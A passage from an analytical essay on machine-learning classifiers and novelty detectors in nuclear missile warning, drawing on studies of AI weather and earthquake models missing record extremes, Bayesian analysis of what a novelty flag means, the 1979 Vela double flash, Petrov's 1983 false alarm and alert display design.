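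But aiming to detect errors instead of novelty does not add information to the features. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that error monitors and novelty detectors often use the same techniques and differ mainly in purpose and in how researchers evaluate them. If a dog produces the same features as a cat, an error monitor that relies on those features will also miss the error.

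Defenders can also cite good test results. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) compared nine detectors built on CLIP, a model that links images with text. On common benchmarks, where the novel images look very different from the familiar ones, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95.

The researchers then ran a more realistic test that combined semantic and covariate shift. The new classes were closely related to the familiar ones, such as Great Pyrenees dogs when the familiar classes included dalmatians, and both groups contained drawings, distorted images and other changes of style. The detector had to flag the new classes without flagging familiar ones that just looked different. AUROCs fell to between 0.62 and 0.75. On satellite photographs of buildings and land use, some from different years, they were only 0.51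 to 0.56.

The satellite result may overstate the problem for missile warning, because the underlying models also classified the familiar types of site badly, with at most about 40 per cent accuracy. A warning classifier should be much more accurate on its own classes. Still, better classification does not guarantee better novelty detection. On photographs from wildlife cameras, extra training raised one model's accuracy from 8 to 41 per cent, while its AUROC for detecting new species fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

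The most practical defence may be to monitor more than the classifier. Dario and colleagues distinguish novelty and error monitors from a monitor of operating conditions, which checks whether a system is working within the limits its designers specified. For a warning classifier, those limits could include the largest number of simultaneous launches in its tests, and a launch counter could detect when a raid exceeded that number. That would make the third premise true for a mass raid, but if the crew treated the counter's signal as a reason to distrust the labels, they would disregard a correct warning, as in the top row of the table.

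## Whether a model trained on smaller events recognises a larger one

The flag rule does harm only when it discards correct labels, so a crew loses little by ignoring flagged outputs if the classifier is usually wrong about events unlike its training data. The calculations so far used an invented figure of 90 per cent for the share of attacks it recognises, and no public test of missile warning provides a measured one. The closest controlled evidence comes from models for storms, heatwaves and earthquakes, because researchers can withhold the largest events during training and then test the model on them.

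### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest experiment of this kind in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

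Cyclones with lower air pressure at their centre are stronger. In ERA5, storms of Category 3 and above on the usual five-point scale have central pressures below roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa), and the researchers counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5. They removed every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, about a quarter of the data. A control set lacked a random quarter of the samples but kept all the strong storms. Another set lacked only the Western Pacific's strong storms, and a fourth lacked only the North Atlantic's. The researchers trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the complete data, then tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

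Networks trained on the complete data, or with random gaps, forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Networks trained without any strong storms consistently predicted too little strengthening. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980. The real storms all fell below 970, so the typical forecast pressure at the peak was at least about 10 hPa too high.

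The error was larger for Hurricane Lee in 2023. In a shorter account of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues put the real pressure at 960 hPa, but no forecast from these networks went below 980 hPa in five days. That error of at least 20 hPa exceeds the difference between the Category 3 and Category 5 thresholds.

Some forecasts began a day after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, so the starting data already showed a tropical storm stronger than any in training. The networks predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths they had trained on.

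Ordinary tests would have missed this failure, because the networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. Their forecasts of the strongest storms also gave no sign of being wrong. This is the bottom row in the earlier table of four outcomes, where the output is wrong and no flag is raised.

### Why storms from another ocean helped

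Networks trained without one basin's strong storms did much better in that basin than networks trained without any strong storms. They predicted that every storm tested there would strengthen, and for many storms they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. On three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data set.

The networks that failed had seen low pressure in training, because the researchers had left in storms at middle latitudes, which also have central pressures below 988 hPa. But contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones. In the tropics, very low pressure goes with very strong wind near the centre, but at middle latitudes it often goes with light wind. A network learns such relations between variables, so it learned nothing useful about hurricanes from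 the low pressures in mid-latitude storms.

Only a strong cyclone from another ocean therefore had both the right relations and enough strength. A Category 2 hurricane was too weak, and a mid-latitude storm with the right pressure had the wrong relations.

The same group named this distinction in a study of the April 2024 Dubai floods. Extrapolation means learning from weaker events of the same kind in the same place. Translocation means learning from similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong. The Dubai storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the area in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

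That seems to be translocation rather than extrapolation. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found many similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and no evidence that the models had learned from weaker storms near Dubai. The evidence is less direct than for the cyclones, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would have cost too much. FuXi, a third model trained on the same historical record, forecast less than 33 millimetres, so a model may not use a suitable example even when its training data contains one.

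### Records of heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than FourCastNet on a much larger set of events, not limited to cyclones. For every patch of land outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they looked up the highest and lowest values between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke those records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

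Over the whole year, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European weather centre. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES beat all of them at nearly every forecast length, and by the widest margin in short forecasts. The AI models also predicted too few records. Testing only on days when a record fell favours any model that predicts extremes too often, so the researchers also tested cases in which the forecast was for a record, and HRES still did better.

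The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. A simple formula describes such a cap. If r is the old record and m the margin, the forecast is:

forecast = r + βm

The model extrapolates perfectly when β is 1 and never forecasts beyond the record when β is 0. Suppose the record is 40 °C and β is 0.25. The model then forecasts 41 °C for a day that reaches 44 °C and 42 °C for a day that reaches 48 °C, so its forecasts are 3 and 6 degrees too low. HRES isn't limited by the record in this way because it calculates the weather from physical equations, which hold at 48 °C as well as at 40 °C.

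Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to get the same events wrong, possibly because they had all learned from the same data. A second classifier trained on the same launches would therefore be a poor substitute for a second type of sensor.

### Models that give a range of outcomes

The models in that comparison each issue a single forecast and are usually trained to minimise average error, which favours smooth, moderate predictions. Newer models generate many possible outcomes, and two studies from October 2026 suggest that these models handle extremes better in some respects.

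*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. One model, FGN, forecast the storm's location better than the ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones from 2025. FGN and GenCast, another AI model, both underestimated the peak winds but preserved the relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between the two, which would be −1 if stronger wind always went with lower pressure, was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data.

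These cyclones were not chosen for being stronger than the training examples, so underestimated peak winds are not always a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and both AI models had trained on it before engineers tuned them on better data. A classifier could learn errors from its sensor records in the same way.

The other study produced errors in the opposite direction. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built a generator that continues a rainstorm from its opening hours. They withheld the 96 Texas storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, then generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 per cent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share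 did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe. For Hurricane Harvey, the median continuation put 268 millimetres of rain on two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, 60 per cent more than the 168 millimetres in the reference data.

This is the best evidence here that a learned model can go beyond its largest examples. But the researchers had set the generator to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to infer from the first hours that one was coming. A warning classifier would have to make that kind of inference.

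*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models are good at predicting where and when an extreme event will happen, while physics-based models are generally better at predicting how severe it will be. In December 2022, for example, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and produced record falls in temperature. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models in routine use, but they did not reproduce the extreme temperature change across it. Only a handful of the studies dealt with records, and almost all of those tested models that issue a single forecast.

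### The largest earthquakes

Earthquake warning is closer to missile warning, because the event has already begun and the system has seconds to judge its size. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. About five seconds after the first sensor triggered, the automatic system estimated the magnitude at 4.3. Three seconds later, when the public warning went out, the estimate was 7.2, and after almost two minutes it was 8.1. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the last estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of about 22 (10^(1.5 × 0.9)).

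The warning still reached people in the north-east more than 15 seconds before the strong shaking. It did not cover Tokyo, where the system underestimated the shaking.

No machine learning was involved. The usual quick formula relied on ground movements lasting up to about six seconds, but the fault took about three minutes to break, so the readings stopped growing with the size of the earthquake. In *Rapid magnitude estimation of great earthquakes for tsunami warning*, Katsumata, Aoki and colleagues listed the lack of awareness of the underestimate at the time as a major problem. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning after about three minutes, and the wave heights it forecast were far too low. It updated the warning about 28 minutes after the earthquake, using data from a GPS buoy at sea.

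The agency later changed its public warnings for cases where its quick estimate is least reliable. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above, it stopped forecasting wave heights and instead warns of a possible "huge tsunami", according to Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*. This is nearly the reverse of the flag rule, because the agency keeps the warning and drops only the wave-height forecast it cannot trust.

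Learned models have trouble with the largest earthquakes. *The transformer earthquake alerting model* (2020) states that a warning system must give reliable warnings of earthquakes larger than any seen in a region, although large ones are rare in training data. The network in *Earthquake magnitude and location estimation from real time seismic waveforms* (2021) underestimated the largest magnitudes. Adding earthquakes from other regions to its training data reduced the problem in Italy and Chile. It made almost no difference in Japan, because the Japanese data already contained most of the large earthquakes and the other regions had few to add.

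*Real-time Earthquake Early Warning with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a network for central Italy that avoided much of the problem. Its developers removed the absolute strength of the shaking from the training labels, so that large and small earthquakes had labels in the same range. The network's magnitude estimates were then as accurate for large earthquakes as for small ones, except for the magnitude 6.0 main shock and a 5.4 aftershock, which had exceeded the range of the recording instruments. Designers of missile warning could do something similar by using a learned model to label each track and ordinary arithmetic to count the labelled tracks.

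### What carries over to missile warning

None of these models classifies missile launches. A cyclone model has to predict how strong a storm will be days from now, and its errors can build up with every six-hour step, whereas a warning classifier only has to identify what the sensors are detecting now. The classifier can also badly misjudge the size of an attack and still choose the right label. If it labels anything above 50 missiles a mass raid, the label is the same whether it estimates 200 or 500.

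A raid consists of single launches, whereas a Category 5 cyclone is not made up of several Category 2 cyclones. The failure to extrapolate in the cyclone experiment is therefore weak evidence about software that labels single tracks.

This evidence is stronger for software that judges a raid as a whole. Such software would learn how the number, timing and origin of launches relate to each other, and would need examples that are both large and of the right kind. Iran's salvos could serve the same purpose as storms from another ocean, but no intercontinental raid has been recorded to add to them. In that respect, missile warning is like the case of Japan, where no other region could supply examples of the largest events.

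An attacker, unlike the weather, can also plan deception. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that is part physics and part learned. They deliberately adjusted the starting conditions of an ordinary hurricane, Fiona, until it turned into a storm like Sandy, which devastated the American East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure of 919 hPa, against 940 for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a storm close to this. An attacker could search for a classifier's weak points in the same way.

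### Two predictions for a mass raid

One prediction is that software judging a whole raid would recognise the attack but undercount it. The formula for weather records can be adapted to show by how much. Let C be the largest raid in the training data and N the real number of missiles:

estimate = C + β(N − C)

The table applies this to a raid of 500. The values of β are invented, since nobody has measured one for missile warning.

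| Largest raid in training | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, as in Iran's attack of October 2024 | 200 | 275 | 350 |
| 4, as in a series of tests | 4 | 128 | 252 |

A crew told of 200 missiles would still know that a large attack was under way, although leaders might think an all-out strike was a limited one. The crew could mistake a report of four missiles for a test, and the error would then be as serious as failing to recognise the attack.

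The rival prediction is that the software would misread the raid altogether. Suppose that the only crowded displays in its training data came from faults and stray test data, as NORAD's did in 1979. Large numbers would then be familiar, but as a sign of error, much as low pressure was familiar to FourCastNet from the wrong kind of storm. Suppose the software learned this score for "fault" over "attack", where n is the number of tracks:

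s = −2 + 0.05n

The model assigns a fault a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which is 27 per cent for 20 tracks, 73 per cent for 60 and 99.97 per cent for 200. The more missiles the enemy launched, the higher the probability the model would assign to a fault, so a novelty detector that looks for uncertainty would not flag a large attack.

Which prediction is right probably depends on where the large examples in the training data came from. The model is more likely to undercount the missiles in a large attack if those examples were real salvos or good simulations, and more likely to mistake the attack for an error if they were all errors.

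The Space Force could test this by copying the cyclone experiment. Engineers would remove every raid of more than 20 missiles from the training data, train the software on the rest and then show it the 200 missiles of October 2024. An estimate of 60 missiles with the label "attack" would support the first prediction, and the label "fault" would support the second. They could then put back the large raids from one war and test the software on those from another, to see whether training carries over between wars as it did between oceans.

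## What a novelty flag can tell an operator

Nobody has published such a test, so a crew that sees a novelty flag does not know how far to trust the label that comes with it. Under the fourth premise, the crew should not trust the label, which could mean either setting it aside and looking for other evidence or carrying on as though the sensors had detected nothing. The earlier calculation, in which crews heed a correct warning in only 4.5 per cent of attacks, assumes the second response. Whether that is reasonable depends on what sets off flags and how often the cause would be an attack.

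### Three readings of a flag

A crew can read a flag in three ways.

- The classifier may be wrong, because it had few similar examples to learn from.
- The sensor may be faulty, so that an ordinary event looks strange.
- Something unprecedented may be happening, such as the first flight of a new missile or an attack.

The earlier toy detector gave a score of 4.0 to a launch with a speed of 2.2 kilometres per second and a brightness of 90. A familiar missile could produce those readings by rising through unusually dry air, which absorbs less infrared light. The classifier might then mistake it for another type. An ordinary missile with a brightness of 50 could produce the same readings if the sensor had drifted 80 per cent too high. A new missile with a hotter motor than any on file could also produce them.

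The detector receives only speed and brightness, so it has to give all three events the same score. Neither a different threshold nor a better formula would separate them. The crew needs information that the detector did not use, such as the sensor's maintenance record, data from a second kind of sensor, or an intelligence report that a test was due.

More than one explanation for a novelty flag can be true at once. If an enemy has jammed a satellite, the sensor data are faulty because something unprecedented is happening. A crew that finds a fault has therefore not ruled out an attack.

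### What a flag does to the odds

A flag's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the flag is if there is an attack than if there is none. Multiplying the prior odds of an attack by this ratio gives the odds after the flag is raised. The table describes an invented year.

| Kind of event | Expected number | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
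| New missile type | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Sensor fault | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| All harmless events | 65 | 6.2% | 4.0 |
| Attack | 0.001 | 95% | 0.00095 |

Before the detector gives its result, the odds that an event is an attack are 0.001 to 65, or 1 to 65,000. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.062, or about 15, which raises the odds to about 1 to 4,200. If there is no flag, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.938, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 19, to about 1 to 1.2 million.

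The flag rule is tempting because almost every flag is harmless. An average year has four flags, and new missiles cause 45 per cent of them, sensor faults 40 per cent and ordinary launches 15 per cent. A crew that assumed every flag was harmless would be wrong about once in 4,200 flags, or about once in a thousand years. But a flag still raises the probability of an attack to 15 times what it was, so a crew that treats it as evidence against an attack is revising its estimate in the wrong direction.

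The likelihood ratio alone does not determine how worried an operator should be. American sensors tracked over 6,000 launches in 2025. If the example had 6,000 ordinary launches instead of 60, a smaller share of harmless events would be flagged, and the likelihood ratio would rise to about 90. However, there would be about 63 harmless flags a year, and the odds that any given flag was an attack would be only 1 to 67,000.

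The example also assumes that the detector works. If it flagged only 2 per cent of attacks, as a detector with the wrong features might, the ratio would be about 0.3 and a flag would be slight evidence against an attack. A flag is evidence of an attack only if the detector flags a larger share of attacks than of harmless events, and nobody has measured the rate for attacks.

### How a crisis changes the figures

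A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is an average that includes many quiet months. In a severe crisis, the chance in a single month might be 1 in 50. Other figures would change too, and not all in the same direction. An enemy might jam sensors and show off new missiles, or both sides might cancel their tests to avoid a misunderstanding.

The next table compares the peacetime year with three versions of such a month. In the first, launches and faults continue at their usual rate. The month with jamming has five ordinary launches, one new missile type and two sensor faults. The month without missile tests has one ordinary launch, of a satellite, and an average of 0.2 faults.

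| Period | Harmless events | Harmless flags | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime year | 65 | 4.0 | 15 | 1 to 4,200 |
| Crisis month, usual activity | 5.4 | 0.33 | 15 | 1 to 18 |
| Crisis month, jamming and new missiles | 8 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 1 to 118 |
| Crisis month, no missile tests | 1.2 | 0.17 | 6.7 | 1 to 9 |

Jamming makes the flag much less informative because it makes strange data common. Even so, the odds of an attack after a flag are about 36 times higher than in peacetime, and more than 450 times higher with no missile tests. A crew that had learned over many years that flags come from tests and faults would badly underestimate the danger in any of these months.

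There is little data from real nuclear crises, as Messmer noted in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Any estimate of the chance of an attack therefore has to come from other sources, mainly strategic warning. A crew watching tracks may not know what the intelligence agencies know, so commanders could tell crews in advance how to treat a flag at each level of tension.

### Why a flag should also weaken "no attack"

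If a novelty flag means that the input is unlike the classifier's training data, it is a reason to doubt whichever label the classifier chose. A flagged "no attack" is no more reliable than a flagged "attack", although discussions of the flag rule usually focus on doubting "attack".

Assume, again with invented figures, that on unflagged events the classifier reports an attack for 90 per cent of real attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless events. On flagged events it does worse, reporting an attack for 60 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of harmless events. Each label therefore has a different likelihood ratio on flagged and unflagged events, which the operator multiplies by the ratio for the flag.

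| Flag | Label | Ratio for the label | Ratio for the flag | Odds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "attack" | 900 | 0.053 | 1 to 1,400 |
| No | "no attack" | 0.10 | 0.053 | 1 to 12 million |
| Yes | "attack" | 6 | 15 | 1 to 700 |
| Yes | "no attack" | 0.44 | 15 | 1 to 9,500 |

The label "no attack" divides the odds of an attack by ten when there is no flag, but by little more than two when there is one. The flag itself raises the odds by more than that, so an event with a flag and the label "no attack" is more likely to be an attack than an event about which the crew knows nothing, for which the odds were 1 to 65,000.

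A flagged "attack" has the highest odds in the table, but crews following the rule would disregard it. If the classifier reported an attack for half of the flagged harmless events, its odds would fall to about 1 to 3,500, below those for an unflagged "attack" but still far above 1 to 65,000.

The fourth premise is therefore right that a flagged label deserves less trust. But even if the crew ignores the label completely, the odds of a real attack given the flag are still 1 to 4,200, and the premise doesn't justify treating them as zero.

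### The double flash of 1979

Early on 22 September 1979, Vela 6911, an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light from somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a very short flash, which fades as the shock wave around the fireball becomes opaque. A second flash follows when the shock wave becomes transparent again, and lasts about 100 times as long. The signal looked like a nuclear explosion except in one respect, and American scientists had to decide what to make of it.

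Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and later data confirmed that all were nuclear explosions, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). This time the satellite's two light sensors disagreed in an unusual way. One was more sensitive, so their readings normally differed, but the relation between them should have stayed the same. If they read 20 and 10 at one moment, the second sensor should have read 10 whenever the first read 20. The readings followed this pattern during the first flash but not the second.

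Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of MIT. In May 1980 the panel judged that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though it said it could not calculate the likelihood. *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980), a memo to the director of the CIA, gave three reasons: there was no persuasive supporting evidence, some earlier signals with a few of the same features had not been nuclear, and the discrepancy had never appeared in a signal from an explosion. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and that the debris had reflected sunlight into the sensors. Unlike a flash on Earth, debris a few metres away could look different to two sensors 30 centimetres apart.

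Some panel members had at first thought the signal probably came from a nuclear explosion. Garwin (2019), in *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, recalled betting two to one that it did. He changed his odds after seeing other unexplained signals, which analysts called the "zoo", and a plot of one sensor's readings against the other's that showed this signal as an outlier. An unnamed member told a journalist that the panel went from four to one in favour of an explosion to four to one against. That divides the odds by 16, about as much as the flag in the invented year multiplies them. But the change reflected all the evidence, including a fruitless search for fallout, not just the disagreement between the sensors.

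Many government experts rejected the panel's conclusion. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) quotes Jack Varona, a senior defence intelligence official, who called the report a "whitewash". A White House memo from January 1980 recorded that the CIA put the probability of a nuclear test at "90% plus". The Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa.

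The experts were choosing among the same three explanations as a crew that sees a novelty flag. The panel thought "nuclear explosion" was probably the wrong label. An engineer at Sandia National Laboratories thought the explosion was real and the ten-year-old satellite had distorted the signal. Several studies proposed an unusual explosion, at the surface and with a large mass around the device, perhaps on a barge. This would explain why the first flash brightened more slowly than expected.

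In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), Wright and De Geer found a weakness in the panel's comparison of the signal with 12 earlier explosions recorded by the same satellite. A memory fault had erased the second half of the satellite's recordings from July 1972 to March 1978, so it had not fully recorded a confirmed explosion with both sensors for seven years. The satellite had aged in the meantime. Its sensors cancelled out background sunlight until a flash triggered them, and the background then appeared in the recording, usually after about 100 milliseconds. In tests after the event, it sometimes appeared within 20 milliseconds and once within two, earlier than the second flash's peak at 53 milliseconds.

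If they are right, the signal was a case of covariate shift caused by a change in the sensor. The panel had considered stray background light an unlikely cause. The sensors had also worked normally in laser tests, though a laser pulse of about a millisecond poorly imitates a nuclear explosion.

The 12 earlier recordings are only weak evidence that real explosions rarely produce the discrepancy. If a fifth of explosions produced it, there would be a 7 per cent chance of seeing it in none of 12 (0.8¹²). At that rate, observing the discrepancy would divide the odds of an explosion by only five, even if every meteoroid strike produced one. The true factor could be much larger, but 12 recordings are too few to show that.

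The comparison also depends on how often a harmless event would look so much like an explosion. Wright and De Geer counted 83 zoo events, of which 39 were dim enough and three lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If the two features are independent, 1.7 per cent of zoo events, or about one in 59, would have both. They concluded that the figure was one in 5,000, so this argument is much weaker than they thought. Their better evidence is that no zoo event's first flash looked so much like a nuclear explosion's in both sensors.

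An odd feature counts against one explanation only if another explains the whole signal better. The panel never developed its meteoroid theory into a model that could reproduce both flashes. In Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Jerry Mullins, a former weapons-laboratory analyst, says he once asked Ruina why the panel had not listed "probabilities that sum to one". Ruina reportedly replied that his job was to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Richard Muller, another panel member, objected that Ruina was not speaking for the rest of the panel, and put the likelihood of an explosion "as close to zero as it gets".

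Later studies mostly favour a nuclear test. A companion article, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), added evidence from underwater sounds and from traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Space.com's *The Vela Incident* describes a 2022 study that found a disturbance in the ozone layer consistent with a shock wave. Garwin wrote "Good paper" in his notes on the 2017 article but kept to the panel's judgement. He said new evidence could change his mind.

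### Whether a flag should raise an alarm

If a flag is evidence of attack, a military could treat the flag itself as an alarm. Press's memo contains the best argument for tolerating the resulting false alarms. He wrote that if Vela had failed, it had "failed safe", because it had given a false alarm instead of missing a real explosion. He advised the agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough that they would still get occasional false alarms.

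An alarm on every flag would also catch attacks that the classifier had mislabelled. In the example, the classifier misses 40 per cent of flagged attacks, and the crew might have no reason to look at them without an alarm.

But Press was writing about nuclear tests. Scientists spent months studying the Vela signal, and a mistake would have caused a diplomatic dispute. Missile crews have only minutes to judge a warning, and a false alarm could set military forces in motion, as NORAD's false alarm did in November 1979. If each alert carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an accidental war, four alerts a year would add a yearly risk of 4 in 10,000, or 40 per cent of the assumed risk of an attack.

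Frequent false alarms also reduce trust. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing either make mistakes. After 20 years and 80 false alarms, a crew might disregard flags even if it had orders not to.

Most of this harm comes from the response to the alarm. Asking a radar crew to check its data four times a year takes little effort, so odds of 1 to 4,200 are enough to justify it, though not enough to justify sending up aircraft. In a crisis the odds might be 1 to 9, which would make a much stronger case for waking senior officials. But a visible alert would also be more dangerous then, because the other side might mistake it for preparations to attack.

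### Petrov and the five missiles

Human operators have not seen a nuclear attack either. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system rated its confidence as "highest". Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction, and he was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile plumes.

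He gave several reasons for his decision. According to Russia Matters, officers had told him many times that an American attack would be massive. He later told *The Washington Post*, in remarks posted by the National Security Archive, that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also knew, according to Messmer, that the system was new and relatively untested. He put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

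Petrov found the five launches strange because he thought they were far too few for a war. A novelty detector would have flagged them as far too many, because five launches in ten minutes would be 16 standard deviations above the mean by the earlier peacetime figures.

Petrov's comparison was more useful than the detector's because he could tell from it which explanation the oddity made less likely. A person can form an idea of an attack from briefings and knowledge of strategy, without having seen one. But that idea may be wrong, and Petrov had no real attack to check his against.

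A real attack that began with five missiles would have looked the same on his screen, and he would presumably have reported a malfunction then too. An attacker might start with a few missiles to kill the country's leaders or to blind its radars before a larger wave, and a single crew might launch a few without authority. Even a massive attack might show only five launches in its first moments. According to armscontrol.ru, the false launches appeared one after another as different clouds began to reflect light, so the number became reassuring only as it stayed at five.

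How much the small number of missiles should have reassured Petrov depends on what share of real attacks would look that small. Suppose nine in ten false alarms show five missiles or fewer, and Petrov thought an attack was as likely as not before he considered the number.

| Share of real attacks that show five missiles or fewer | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/90 | 1.1% |
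| 20% | 1/4.5 | 18% |

If the chance of attack was 18 per cent, reporting a malfunction would have been a dangerous gamble. Petrov's success does not show which row was closer to the truth, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right in 1983.

People can know facts that a classifier's inputs leave out. In October 1960, American officers doubted a radar warning of a Soviet attack partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. But context can also mislead people. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew that expected American retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. Human judgement is a useful check on a flag when it adds separate evidence rather than just the operators' expectations.

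### Displays that say more than "unfamiliar"

Some of the difficulty comes from reducing an unusual event to a single word or number. A display could instead name the feature that caused the flag, because software can calculate how much each feature contributed to the score. In the toy example, brightness contributed 98 per cent of the squared score for the launch with the very bright motor.

| Event | Bare flag | Flag that names the feature |
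|---|---|---|
| Launch with a very bright motor | Unfamiliar | Brightness 90, usually about 50; speed normal |
| Forest fire | Unfamiliar | Not moving; brightness normal |
| Fast but dim launch | Unfamiliar | Brightness 30, about 66 expected at this speed |

With the fuller message, an operator can dismiss the fire at once. The fast but dim launch needs a comparison with other fast launches. Given the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, a launch two standard deviations faster than average should be 1.6 standard deviations brighter than average. This gives the 66.

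Naming the odd feature was not enough to explain the Vela signal, because everyone knew which feature was odd and still disagreed about its cause. Naming a feature helps most when the crew has a record of what has caused the same oddity before, including in sensors of the same age.

A second improvement would be to flag tracks and raids separately. A test of a new missile should set off only a track flag, while a mass attack with familiar missiles should set off mainly a raid flag. One combined flag hides this difference. Suppose that of the four harmless flags a year, an average of only 0.05 concern the size of a raid, mostly because of stray test data. Suppose also that 70 per cent of attacks set off the raid flag and another 25 per cent set off only a track flag.

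| Flag | Harmless flags a year | Share of attacks | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, combined | 4.0 | 95% | 15 | 1 to 4,200 |
| Raid | 0.05 | 70% | 910 | 1 to 71 |
| Track only | 3.95 | 25% | 4.1 | 1 to 16,000 |

A harmless cause would set off the raid flag about once in 20 years, which is rare enough to justify a serious response each time. The crew could treat track flags as routine without missing most attacks, but it could miss a small attack with an unfamiliar missile, which would set off only the track flag.

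Designers could also change the label. Petrov's satellite detected infrared light, from which the software inferred a "launch" and a "missile strike." A screen that showed "flash" would have described the measurement and left the conclusion to him. Horowitz and colleagues note that alerts like the ones he faced get an operator's attention but can also make people more inclined to trust the machine. A plainer word might reduce that effect, although nobody appears to have tested this on missile-warning crews.

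If the display labeled every track "flash", a crew facing 200 familiar missiles would take far too long to sort them by hand. The display could instead keep "launch" for most tracks and switch to "flash" only when the detector flags one. In a raid of 200 familiar missiles, about two tracks would then read "flash". If nearly all the missiles were unfamiliar, the crew would see about 190 rising flashes and their headings, and could still tell that something large was on its way.
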